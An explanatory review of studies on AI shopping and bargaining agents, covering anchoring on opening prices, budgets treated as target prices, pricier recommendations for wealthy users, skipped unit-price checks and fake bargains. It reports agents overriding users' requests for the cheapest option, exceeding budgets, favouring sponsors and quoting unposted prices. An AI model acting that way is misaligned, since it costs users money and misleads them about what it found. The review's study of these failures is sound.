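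Speaking first helped two of the three Gemini buyers. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $22 less than when the seller opened at $550, and Gemini 1.0 Pro paid $35.50 less. Oh and colleagues describe this as a possible first-mover advantage for buyers, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $4.20 more when it spoke first. One possible reason is that a buyer's first bid can anchor the price too high. A buyer that opens at $470 has little chance of paying $450. The researchers also found a GPT-4o-mini buyer that bid $480, went down to $475 and $450 in later rounds, and then returned to $480, which the seller accepted.

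A pass-through close to 50% could come from meeting halfway between two offers. If a buyer bids $400, the halfway price is $475 when the seller opened at $550 and $460 when the seller opened at $520. The agents sometimes use this rule. In the GPT-4o-mini negotiation, the seller asked for $550, received a bid of $480, and suggested they "meet in the middle at $515". Meeting halfway sounds fair and resembles the even split in bargaining theory, but the even split divides the distance between the two sides' reservation prices, not their offers. A seller can raise the midpoint between the offers by asking for more. An agent that treats this midpoint as the fair price is answering an easier question than what price is fair, even if its estimate of the camera's value never changes.

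Some of the pass-through may also have been sensible inference, because the buyers couldn't see the seller's cost. That cost was the same in both versions, but as far as a buyer could tell, a seller asking $550 for the camera might have paid more for it than one asking $520.

### Opening terms in a supply contract

In the supply-chain study by Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer does know the seller's cost. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Both know the costs and prices and how much each side loses by waiting, but only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Their combined profit is highest when the order matches average demand. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained against copies of themselves. The buyer made the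 first offer in 1,080 negotiations, and the seller did in another 1,080.

The study reports how strongly the opening terms correlate with the final ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the opening terms predict the final ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship.

| Terms and who opened | All negotiations | High-demand buyers | Low-demand buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
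| Quantity, buyer opened | 0.911 | 0.349 | 0.310 |
| Payment, buyer opened | 0.862 | 0.687 | 0.628 |
| Quantity, seller opened | 0.164 | 0.435 | 0.269 |
| Payment, seller opened | 0.381 | 0.725 | 0.478 |

Most of the 0.911 correlation between opening and final quantities reflects buyers' demand rather than anchoring. High-demand buyers opened by asking for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6, and final quantities also mostly reflected demand. Among buyers with the same demand, the correlation falls to about 0.33. The opening quantity accounts for 83% of the variation in final quantities overall, but only 10% to 12% within either group.

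The seller didn't know the buyer's demand when it opened, and it proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two best quantities. The quantity then moved up or down depending on the buyer. That is why the correlation across all negotiations is so low in this case, although it is moderate within each group.

The seller's opening payment is the measure that bears most directly on the question about price. It tells the buyer nothing new about the seller's cost, which the buyer already knows is $30 a unit, yet its correlation with the final payment is 0.725 for high-demand buyers. This is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the researchers had assigned the opening payments at random, because the agents chose them and other factors influenced both the opening and final payments. One factor is patience, which the researchers varied. A seller that loses little by waiting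 has good reason to ask for more and to hold out for it. The average price was $45.18 a unit when the seller lost little by waiting and the buyer lost a lot, and $37.44 in the opposite case. The table also combines nine models, some of which both open and settle higher than others. Nor does the correlation show how many dollars the final payment rises for each extra dollar in the opening payment.

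Liang and Xu compared the results with a theoretical benchmark, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given the other's strategy and draws the correct conclusions from the offers it sees. The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and obtained 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit, so they rarely lost much by choosing bad terms. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. After subtracting the profit lost to delay, they kept 66.2% of the possible profit, compared with 96.4% in the benchmark.

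They also divided the profit more evenly than the theory predicts. When patience strongly favoured the seller, the buyers got 40.2% of the profit, compared with about 13% in the benchmark. When it strongly favoured the buyer, they got 70.9%, compared with about 91% in the benchmark. The agents may not have been motivated by fairness, because a language model that classified their turns in the same study found public appeals to fairness alongside purely self-interested private reasoning in about 56% of them. The researchers treat that figure as exploratory.

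Buyers got 54.1% of the profit when they made the first offer and 52.8% when the seller did, so going first brought almost no advantage. If these agents simply stayed near the first offer, and whoever made it asked for most of the profit, the advantage should have been clear. This result fits poorly with the gains two of the Gemini buyers made by going first in AgoraBench, although those gains came from older models and far fewer negotiations.

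An aggressive opening may still work against an agent that doesn't respond with an equally aggressive offer. Gemini 3 Pro often claimed 82% to 92% of the profit in its first offer. When it bargained against a copy of itself, which did the same, the buyer got 53.9%. Against GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, Gemini 3 Pro got 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, the best result of the three models in both roles. The researchers link this to its aggressive openings and small concessions afterwards, but they did not vary either one separately.

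### Separating inference from bias

None of the three studies has everything needed to tell a sensible response to an opening price from an excessive one.

| Study | Buyer knows the seller's cost | Only the opening price changes | Seller's later offers follow a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takenami and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Oh and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Liang and Xu | yes | no | no |

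A better test would combine all three features. The printer test suggested earlier, which varies shop C's opening price while the agent knows the shop's cost, already has the first two. The agent would also need a full description of the printer, so that it has no reason to infer quality from the price. The shop would have to make the same second offer, say $215, whether it opened at $220 or $240, because a shop that concedes less after a high opening would raise the final price even against a sensible buyer. If the agent's next bid, or the highest price it accepts, is still greater after the $240 opening, the opening price has influenced the agent.

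Running the same test with the cost hidden would show how much the agent infers from the price. If the pass-through were 50% with the cost hidden and 20% with the cost known, the 20% would be bias, and the other 30 percentage points would come from treating the price as evidence. Whether 30 points is the right amount depends on how opening prices relate to costs in the market.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) already provides much of what such a test needs. In it, 13 agents bargain against a simulated counterpart that follows fixed rules, so differences in the results come from the agents. The program has the counterpart's reservation price and can calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe about it after each offer. The researchers also ask the agents what they believe, and in some runs they tell them the truth. Randomizing the opening price in those runs would provide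 most of the missing experiment.

### Old models and newer ones

The clearest evidence of a pull toward the opening price comes from old models. Takenami and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and their contemporaries, and the camera test used Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. The supply-chain study includes more recent models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but its correlations combine all nine models, so they don't show whether the newer ones stay closer to the opening price or move further from it. The study also suggests that more reasoning alone may not protect a buyer. When the researchers raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, it reached agreement faster, but the buyer's share of the profit did not change measurably.

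Oh and colleagues also tested newer buying agents in AgoraBench, though not in the anchoring test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to a deal in 99.8% of its single-product negotiations, paying an average of $295, only $6.10 under budget. GPT-5.1 averaged $22.50 under budget. When the researchers gave the agents the scoring formula and told them to keep estimating the seller's cost, those savings rose to $19.60 and $30.70. A cost estimate gives an agent another number to bargain from besides the opening price, but the formula also directly rewarded lower prices. Claude Sonnet 4.5's original result is hard to interpret because sellers in this benchmark always open above the buyer's budget. An agent that finishes $6 under budget may have stayed as close to the seller's opening price as it could afford, or it may have treated the budget as the price to pay.

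## Accepting what the user can afford: budget and wealth experiments

An experimenter can test whether an agent treats the budget as the price to pay by changing the budget while keeping the product and the seller the same. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Automated but Risky Game* with nine language models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### One car, five budgets

The researchers collected 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes) with their retail prices, and had GPT-4o estimate what each one cost the seller. They drew 50 of these products for the negotiations. Every model bargained as a buyer against every model as a seller, including itself. Each pair negotiated over each product five times, each time with a different budget, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations.

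Both sides had the retail price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost and only the buyer had the budget. The buyer spoke first, and the negotiation could last up to 30 rounds. The buyer's main goal was the "lowest possible price within budget", and it had to refuse anything above the budget.

One of the products was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596.

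| Budget level | Budget for the Camry | Smallest discount that fits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × retail | $32,394 | none |
| Retail | $26,995 | none |
| Halfway between wholesale and retail | $24,296 | 10% |
| Wholesale | $21,596 | 20% |
| 0.8 × wholesale | $17,277 | 36% |

The lowest budget is below the seller's cost, so any agreement there means that one side broke its instructions.

Zhu and colleagues measured the buyer's success by the price reduction rate, which is the discount as a share of the retail price:

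price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) / retail price

A buyer that gets the Camry for $25,000 has saved $1,995, and $1,995 / $26,995 is 7.4%.

This seller should accept no less than $21,596, however much money the buyer has. A buyer looking for the lowest possible price therefore has no reason to bargain differently with a budget of $32,394 than with one of $26,995. The budget should only rule out prices above it.

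### Settling as soon as the price fits

The average discount shrank as the budget grew. The largest and smallest averages differed by nearly 9 percentage points, which would be about $2,400 on the Camry. Buyers whose budgets were at or above the retail price tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell within the budget, which Zhu and colleagues call early settlement. Buyers with smaller budgets kept negotiating.

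The experiment's design accounts for some of the 9-point gap. A buyer with $21,596 can't buy the Camry without a 20% discount, so any deal it makes within budget will look like hard bargaining. The seller may also lower its price more readily for a buyer that says it can't pay more. The fairest comparison is between a budget equal to the retail price and one 20% higher, because neither requires a discount. The 9-point figure covers the whole range of budgets, so it overstates how much less buyers try when they have more money.

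Early settlement is satisficing with the budget as the threshold. The buyer's goal was to get a low price and stay within budget. The budget is much easier to check because that only requires comparing two numbers. Whether $25,000 is the lowest possible price depends on the seller's cost, which the buyer didn't know. An agent that stops once the price is within budget is using the budget to decide when to accept, although its instructions gave the budget only as a limit.

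An agent that wanted to be fair could make a related mistake. Suppose it guesses the Camry's wholesale cost correctly, takes its $32,394 budget as the most the user would pay, and aims for the midpoint between the two. That midpoint is $26,995, exactly the retail price, which the user could pay without bargaining. The user's walk-away price is at most the retail price, and the midpoint between that and the wholesale cost is $24,296.

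### Paying more than the list price

Some buyers paid more than the retail price even though they had known it from the start. This usually happened when the buyer had the largest budget. The researchers read a sample of these conversations and often found the same sequence: the seller asked early on what the buyer could spend, the buyer answered, the seller based its price on that figure, and the buyer accepted without objecting.

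Suppose the Camry's buyer reveals a budget of $32,394 and the seller asks for $30,000. The price is $2,394 under budget but $3,005 above the list price. None of the usual accounts of a fair price would support it. Under dual entitlement, for example, the posted price is the reference, and the seller's costs haven't changed, so a higher price isn't justified. The mistaken even split also goes no higher than $26,995.

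GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the two DeepSeek models avoided these overpayments. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen2.5 models overpaid some of the time. The paper's main text shows an instruction not to reveal the budget "unless necessary", but the full prompt in its appendix omits it, so it's unclear how far these buyers departed from their instructions.

A budget can raise the price in two ways. The seller may learn the budget and ask for more, or the buyer agent may bargain less hard because it has money to spare. Keeping the budget secret addresses only the first, and perhaps not completely. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that a seller can infer what a user would pay from the way a buyer agent presents that user, even if the agent never states a budget.

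Fixed prices remove the seller's influence. If an agent still picks more expensive options for wealthier users, the cause must be how the agent chooses.

### From a budget to a guess about wealth

In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University tested this with 13 models and about 325,000 runs. The agent had to recommend five options from a catalogue of 200 whose prices were the same for everyone. The catalogues included flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans ($85 to $1,350 a month) and doctoral programmes in computer science.

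The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in five traits: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each trait had two levels, and the users covered every combination, so the 16 rich users and the 16 poor users had the same mix of the other four traits. In the main condition, the agent could look up any of the traits before making its recommendations, but it did not have to. Nothing in the requests indicated the user's income.

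The measure was the average price of the five recommendations for rich users minus the average for poor users. These are some of the gaps:

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to rich users in every catalogue where the researchers had enough valid results. Nearly all the models looked up the user's finances in most runs, but this didn't always lead them to recommend pricier options to rich users. GPT-5-nano looked up finances in 87% of runs but recommended flights at almost the same prices to both groups.

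The agents' recommendations rose in price for rich users more than they fell for poor ones. Compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user, the agents recommended flights that cost on average $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor ones. For insurance, the differences were $172 more and $14 less. When requests stated no preference about price, rich users' recommendations rose by about 36 percentile points in the catalogue, while poor users' hardly moved. So the agents' usual recommendations were already close to what they gave poor users.

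Agents also did this in a condition where they had no financial profile, only an inbox of ten emails with the same subject lines for rich and poor users. One email about a tax filing mentioned either $847,000 in capital gains or $31,400 in wages. When agents could open all ten emails, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as with the profile. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $59 in that case, but $248 when it could open only two emails. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models open the financial emails first, and that the other emails then dilute the effect. When the agents saw only the subject lines, no model showed a significant gap.

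These users were invented, and were much more sharply rich or poor than most people. The agents also made recommendations rather than purchases, in a single exchange and under a neutral system prompt. OpenAI replied that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds*. The dollar gaps therefore may not carry over to a real shopping service, although their direction was the same in models from four developers.

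### Asking for the cheapest flight

The table averages over four kinds of request: for a flight, for the cheapest flight, for the most comfortable flight, and for a flight under $200. The request for the cheapest flight is the most revealing because the five cheapest flights in the catalogue are the same for everyone, so the gap should be zero.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for rich users who asked for the cheapest flight, $208 more than the $128 average for poor users who asked the same thing. The rich users' average was also $245 above the cheapest available flight, which was $91, although even a list of the five cheapest flights would average a little over $91. The models' responses rarely included any mention of weighing cost against other factors.

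Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an agent with information about the user's finances interprets "cheapest" as cheap for someone with that much money. If they are right, the agent uses its guess about the user's wealth as agents used the budget in the car negotiations, to decide which prices are acceptable before looking for something suitable among them. Niloofar Mireshghallah, one of the researchers, objected to this in Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals*, saying that "knowing I can afford more should not change that goal".

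GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on this request, with gaps of $21 and $20. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was a tenth of its $198 average. If both figures come from the same runs, and its gap under the $200 limit was close to zero, its gap on the other two requests must have averaged nearly $390. Its recommendations therefore depended heavily on wealth when the user left room for judgement, and only slightly when the user named a goal. Users of such a model who want the cheapest flight could avoid most of the problem by asking for it.

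### Whether richer users want better things

A traveller with a high income may well prefer a direct flight and a wider seat, and a good human travel agent would probably guess this. The more expensive recommendations did tend to be better products. Rich users got more direct flights, better cabins, and insurance plans with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does). Priyanshu and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their experiment whether this helped or hurt when the request was plain.

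The argument is more convincing for flights than for insurance. Someone with large savings can pay a medical bill that would ruin someone without any, so wealth is in one respect a reason to buy less cover. A rich user might still want more cover, but an agent should ask before spending an extra $284 a month.

In another experiment, *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offered 23 models a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at roughly twice the price, with a system prompt that encouraged them to favour sponsors. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose requests suggested high status and 48.6% of those whose requests suggested low status. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial, so the more expensive flight wasn't on a better airline on average. This weakens a similar defence of the models in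 the travel blog View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, which argues that a wealthier traveller might gladly pay extra for Emirates over British Airways.

How much money matters to each user may explain that result better than taste does. An extra $700 hurts a rich traveller less, so a model weighing the user's loss against the sponsor's gain might favour the sponsor more readily. This can't justify the gaps that Priyanshu and colleagues found, since their experiment had no sponsor. Not every model behaves this way with sponsors either, as Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost identically.

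In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) gave five models a list of 100 real restaurants near a neighbourhood and asked for ten that would suit a user of a given age, sex, income and place of residence. The typical bill at the restaurants the models chose for households earning over $200,000 was more than twice that for households earning under $25,000. The researchers then repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini and gave every user the same budget, between $35 and $45 a head depending on the city. The bill at the restaurants recommended to the richest users was still $13.30 higher than at those recommended to the poorest.

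Chen and colleagues call the remaining difference bias because it rests on expectations about a type of person, not on anything the user asked for. Since the users set the same spending limit, the model wasn't only matching restaurants to what each user could afford. The difference could still reflect real tastes, because rich people may like expensive restaurants even when they set the same limit as everyone else.

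The $208 gap on the cheapest flight and the car negotiations are the best evidence that agents sometimes act on what a user can afford instead of what the user asked for. Taste can't explain either result. The flight users had stated their preference and the agent overrode it. The Camry is the same car whatever the buyer's budget, so a buyer that pays more for it gets nothing extra. The average gaps on flights and insurance are weaker evidence of a failure, because they include plain requests where a guess about taste could be reasonable.

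### Hard caps and where to set them

A price limit narrowed the gap between rich and poor users more than a request for the cheapest option did. When users asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though it remained for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some of this follows from how low the cap was. Priyanshu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of the catalogue, which excluded about three-quarters of the flights. Recommendations could then range only from $91 to $200, instead of up to $883, so no agent that obeyed the cap could produce a gap above $109. A user who says "under $600" leaves far more room for the agent's guess about their wealth to affect the recommendation.

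The other experiments suggest that loose limits have much less effect. The restaurant budget was set at the 80th percentile of local prices, and most of the differences between groups of users remained. In the car negotiations, the largest budget was 20% above the retail price and led some buyers to pay more than retail. The experiments used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show exactly where a cap stops working. Repeating the flight requests with caps of $200, $400 and $600 would test this directly.

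Loose limits can also mislead people. Larson and Hamilton (2012), in *When Budgeting Backfires*, propose that a price limit makes shoppers judge price and quality separately. Once an option is within the limit, quality counts for more in the final decision, and shoppers may spend more than they would have without a limit. According to BYU News' *Budgeting backfires*, the effect appeared in six experiments and reached 50% in some cases. An agent choosing flights could similarly use the cap to screen out options and then pick the best of those left. This can't explain what happened with the Camry, because there was only one car to choose.

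To set a tight cap, users also need to know something about prices, which many hope to learn from the agent. Someone who doesn't know that flights to Chicago start at $91 can't tell whether $200 is strict or generous. If the cap is too low, the agent may find nothing, or it may bargain for a long time with a seller that can't go any lower. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker buyers with low budgets often kept haggling until the 30 rounds ran out. Asking for the cheapest flight under $300 is safer than giving only the cap or only the goal, because the cap limits what the agent can spend if it misreads "cheapest", and the goal gives it a reason not to spend the full $300.

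Agents also sometimes exceed their budgets. Across all five budget levels, Qwen2.5-7B agreed to a price above its limit in 11.8% of negotiations, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, GPT-4.1 in 2.2% and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.5%. All of these violations happened when the budget was below the retail price, which is also where a limit is most useful against steering. A payment system that declines any charge above the limit would stop these purchases. It could also enforce a generous limit without telling the agent the figure, so the agent couldn't treat it as an acceptable price or reveal it to a seller.

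Withholding the right information helps with wealth too. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked the financial part of the profile, the flight gaps for all 13 models fell to between −$11 and $17. Blocking the user's job instead raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. The agent could still look up the user's finances and may have relied on them more.

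## Choosing the low sticker price: unit prices, delivery charges and fake bargains

An agent given a budget can also spend too little. *ComboShoppingBench*, a 2026 test in which agents fill shopping baskets using coupons, includes requests to spend "around" a certain sum. Only 49% of the baskets for these requests cost roughly what the user had asked for, and 36% cost too little. Underspending may please the user, unless the low price leaves out other charges. In the printer example, shop B had the lowest sticker price but the highest total cost.

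An agent can choose a low sticker price over a lower total cost for three reasons. The shop may not publish the total, the agent may not look up the figures it needs, or the agent may have the total and still choose badly. These problems need different remedies, even though all three can lead to the same purchase. Clearer instructions won't help if the shop hid its delivery charge, and an agent that already has the total doesn't need a clearer website.

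### Coffee by weight

*Shopping by algorithm*, a working paper by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, revised in October 2026, examines what agents look up when they shop. Wadi and Ma built a simulated shop called Tool-Lab, where an agent has to request each detail of a product separately before it chooses. Market Business News describes one experiment in which eight language models shopped for coffee. The models' goal was either specific, asking for the lowest price per weight, or more vaguely worded. Requests were either free or cost a simulated $10 each.

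The table gives the share of sessions in which the agent chose the coffee with the lowest unit price, averaged over the eight models.

| Goal | Free requests | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

Vague wording lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points when requests were free, and charging for requests lowered it by 11 points when the goal was specific. Together they lowered it by 65 points, far more than the separate effects would suggest.

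The log of requests helps explain the bad choices. Suppose one coffee costs $11.80 for 8 ounces and another costs $15.60 for 12 ounces. The first has the lower sticker price, but it costs about $1.48 an ounce, compared with $1.30 for the second. If an agent buys the first and its log contains only two requests, one for each price, it can't have compared unit prices, because it never had the weights. An experimenter who saw only the purchase couldn't rule out a mistake in division or a preference for small bags.

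The log is more useful for ruling facts out than for showing which ones affected the agent's choice. An agent that requested both weights might still have ignored them. If it requested neither, it might have considered weight but wrongly assumed that coffee comes in standard bags.

The models often skipped the package weight and the cents when they had the vague goal and the $10 charge. Tool-Lab listed dollars and cents as separate details, which no real shop does, so the researchers repeated part of the test with the full price as one detail. Models could still skip the weight in that version.

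### Why the weight went first

In the example, an agent needs two requests to compare the coffees' sticker prices and four to compare their unit prices. The two prices are enough to rank the coffees, but the weights help only if the agent has both of them and the prices. To save requests, an agent can therefore skip the weights and still rank the coffees, but it will rank them by sticker price when it should use unit price.

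The specific goal also mentions weight, whereas an agent with the vague goal has to work out that weight matters. The models could evidently do this, since they usually found the best unit price when requests were free. They seem to have treated weight as worth checking only when that was free. This looks like attribute substitution, with the models using the sticker price in place of the unit price, though they may have done this deliberately to save money.

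Saving money would have been a good reason to skip the weights. In the example, looking up the two weights costs $20, while buying the better coffee saves about $2.10 on 12 ounces. *Paying to Know* (2026), which proposes markets where agents buy verified product information, gives the sensible rule of stopping when the next fact is worth less than its price. By that rule, if the $10 fee for each weight were real money, the agents would have been right to skip them. The agents with the specific goal found the best unit price 83% of the time, but would usually have spent far more on looking than they could save. The percentages in the table measure which coffee the agent chose and don't account for what it spent finding it.

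The 29% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary shopping, where reading another line of a listing costs a fraction of a cent. Agents seem willing to look when it costs so little. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with field data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions and found that the agents searched more extensively. The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page, but more reasoning effort reduced that gap in every model that showed it.

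Some agents also consider more than the sticker price when the task calls for it. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), agents made purchases for a manager. They had to find the supplier with the lowest landed cost, which is the price plus the cost of getting the goods to the buyer, among those that could deliver in time. They completed every task correctly. The study was mainly about when an agent should interrupt its user, so the purchases may have been fairly easy.

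Looking up prices isn't enough for harder purchases. In *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026), agents had to calculate the cost of the chemicals for a reaction, which suppliers sell in packs of particular sizes. Agents that didn't use the price-lookup tools almost always failed, but those that did often kept querying without settling on a valid set of packs or finishing the calculation.

### Totals that shops don't publish

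According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), Wadi and Ma attribute the skipped details to how the shop organises its information. The paper tests shops instead of agents. The team behind it works for Evolutionairy AI, a company with a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

An October 2026 assessment covered 330 online merchants, nearly all of them retailers, using the same imaginary order for each. The order was for one item, delivered to a Manhattan address, at a total no more than 25% above the displayed price. A program fetched an offer page and the shop's policy pages, and fixed rules were used to determine whether the total could be worked out from them.

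| Could the program determine the total? | Merchants |
|---|---|
| Yes | 18 |
| No, because of tax | 137 |
| No, because of shipping | 41 |
| Unresolved | 134 |

The unresolved cases include pages that the program couldn't find or read, and pages that the rules couldn't interpret.

Missing tax is probably less serious than the table suggests. The rules counted the total as unknown if a page said that tax applied without giving the rate, which an agent could look up. Sales tax in New York City is just under 9%, well within the 25% allowance. Tax also rarely changes which shop is cheapest, because it adds the same percentage to the same goods delivered to the same address. A delivery charge can easily change the ranking, as it did for printer B.

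The rules were also too strict. When an AI model checked 192 of their results on prices, delivery and returns, it agreed with 85% of the passes but only 57% of the failures. Most of the disagreements were about terms that the shop had stated. So more than 18 shops probably publish enough to work out a total, though the check doesn't show how many more.

The program never opened a shopping cart, and many shops calculate tax and delivery only there. A real agent with its user's permission could fill a cart, read the total and leave, but comparing five shops would mean filling five carts. For many purchases, then, a total that seems unavailable can be found with more effort, and Tool-Lab suggests that agents with vague goals look up less information when doing so takes a lot of effort.

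De Valois-Franklin and colleagues also examined four large companies in more detail, with one order each.

- A resort quoted a nightly rate that included a mandatory charge but didn't say whether it included tax.
- A hotel stated a mandatory nightly fee for the dates its website showed by default, but not for the dates the user wanted.
- A subscription service gave its monthly price but not the cost of the equipment, shipping or tax. Those appeared only in an ordering process that the site asked automated visitors not to enter.
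- An airline gave a clear total, but its policy pages conflicted on what a customer would get back after cancelling.

The resort's missing tax made no difference. The user wanted free cancellation until the day before arrival, and the resort clearly didn't offer it, so the agent could reject the room without calculating the total. At the airline, it was uncertain whether the ticket could be refunded. That affects the possible cost, because a traveller who may have to cancel is better off with a refundable $180 ticket than a non-refundable one at the same price.

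Laws on price display only partly solve the problem. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and live-event tickets to advertise a total price, but that total may exclude government charges and shipping. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that a hotel can therefore comply with the rule while an agent still can't check its price against a strict budget.

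An agent that can't find a total should tell the user so, but chatbots often supply a number anyway. BeSeenByAI, which sells services to make websites more visible to AI systems, found 136 sites that published no price and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, what each company charged. They gave a price in 78.5% of their answers, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted*. Some of those prices may have been correct, since the assistants also drew on review and comparison sites. But the assistants disagreed with one another on about two in five of the sites where their answers could be compared, often because they quoted different plans or billing periods.

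### Choosing badly with the total in hand

The clearest test of an agent that already has the total comes from Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*. The agent chooses between two subscriptions or declines both. It is told what each service is worth to the user, how long the contract runs and how much the user will use it. The total payment is:

total = setup fee + months × (monthly charge + excess-use charge − credit)

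The excess-use charge applies to any use beyond a free allowance, and the credit applies only if monthly use reaches a set level. Each contract states all its terms, but some list them in an awkward order or give yearly amounts that the agent has to convert.

Ning tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, in several versions of this task. In one, the model had only the contracts, and in another it also had the correct totals. In a third, the model wrote out the calculation for each contract, and ordinary software then computed the totals and chose the better deal. Each version covered 7,776 decisions. The reasoning limits are in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process.

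| What the agent had | Reasoning limit | Chose the best option | Accepted a loss-making contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts only | 256 tokens | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| Contracts only | 1,024 tokens | 57.9% | 20.6% |
| Contracts and correct totals | 256 tokens | 68.6% | 24.8% |
| Contracts and a calculator | 256 tokens | 84.0% | 3.6% |

Giving the agent the correct totals, with the same reasoning limit, raised its success rate from 33.0% to 68.6%. It then only had to subtract each total from the corresponding value, pick the larger result, and decline if both were negative. But in a quarter of decisions, it still accepted a contract that cost more than the service was worth.

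The model may have made a mistake while using the totals, or run out of tokens halfway through, so the result doesn't establish that it ignored them. An 8-billion-parameter model limited to 256 tokens is also far weaker than the agents people would use to shop in late 2026. The result shows that supplying the total doesn't guarantee a good choice, but it doesn't show how often a leading model would fail.

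With the calculator, the errors came at an earlier step. In one case, the true total costs of two contracts were 166.8 and 288.0, and their services were worth 288 and 348, so the first would have gained the user 121.2 and the second only 60. The model added correctly but left out some charges, which gave totals of 129 and 162. This made the second contract look better, and the software chose it.

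Ning also calculated how sellers would set prices if they could anticipate each kind of buyer. Sellers facing the buyer with the calculator gained by adding a monthly markup of 4, while sellers facing the buyer with correct totals did best with no markup. As a result, buyers ended up about 20 units better off with the totals than with the calculator, even though they made good choices less often. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from a loss of 13 to a gain of 34 when Ning recalculated it on resampled scenarios.

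A buyer can also read about a charge and then fail to avoid it. In a car-rental simulation in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had a language model play a renter with a day of appointments and errands. The rental cost about $70 a day, plus a preselected optional extra of up to $12. The renter could cancel the extra online before a deadline stated deep in the agreement. The model opened the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals.

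A second copy of the same model, acting as the renter's assistant, largely solved the problem. The renter avoided the extra on 93% of rentals when the assistant could only advise and on 97% when it could also cancel. Huang and Xiao conclude that the renter had trouble acting on information, not getting it. That is plausible, but a renter that opens a twenty-clause agreement may still miss the clause that matters, so the assistant may have helped partly by pointing it out.

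Ning's excess-use charge is also the closest these experiments come to running costs, because the user's bill depends on how much they use the service. The printer problem is harder because the subscription contract contains every charge, whereas toner is a separate product that the user buys later, perhaps from another shop. The agent has to realise that it should look for the toner price. No one seems to have published a test in which an agent must discover for itself that a cheap machine has expensive supplies or wears out early.

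### A $6 candle with 39,000 reviews

Some sticker prices are low because the offer isn't genuine. The writer behind the website No Hacks tested agents on such offers on 14 and 15 November 2026 and described the results in Search Engine Journal. The test consisted of 6,156 simulated shopping trips for six kinds of Christmas present, using nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On each trip, the agent could search ten invented listings, ask the user a question and buy.

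On 3,240 of the trips, one listing was a fake bargain. It had a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and cost a fifth to a quarter as much as the others. The fake candle, for instance, cost $6 and had 39,000 reviews, while the real ones cost $24 to $40. The agents bought the fake on 37% of these trips.

The wording of the request made a large difference.

| The user asked for | Bought the fake |
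|---|---|
| A present, with no stated preference | 19% |
| The very best | 40% |
| The best value | 53% |

"Best value" may have directed the agents to the low price, but price can't be the whole explanation, because asking for "the very best" also doubled purchases of the fake. The fake had the highest rating as well as the lowest price. On shelves without the fake, agents bought the listing with a 4.9 rating 78% of the time and a listing with a genuinely lower price only 16% of the time, so the rating usually counted for more than an ordinary discount. A test could show how much each contributed by giving one fake a perfect rating and a normal price, and another a normal rating and a very low price.

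If the listings were honest, the $6 candle would be the best value, so the agents' main mistake was to believe them. Even a suspicious buyer might take the risk. Suppose a good candle is worth $35 to the user and a real one costs $30, for a gain of $5. The $6 candle is the better bet if its chance of being genuine is above about 31%. But this calculation leaves out the trouble of having no present at Christmas and the risk of a dishonest shop having the user's card details.

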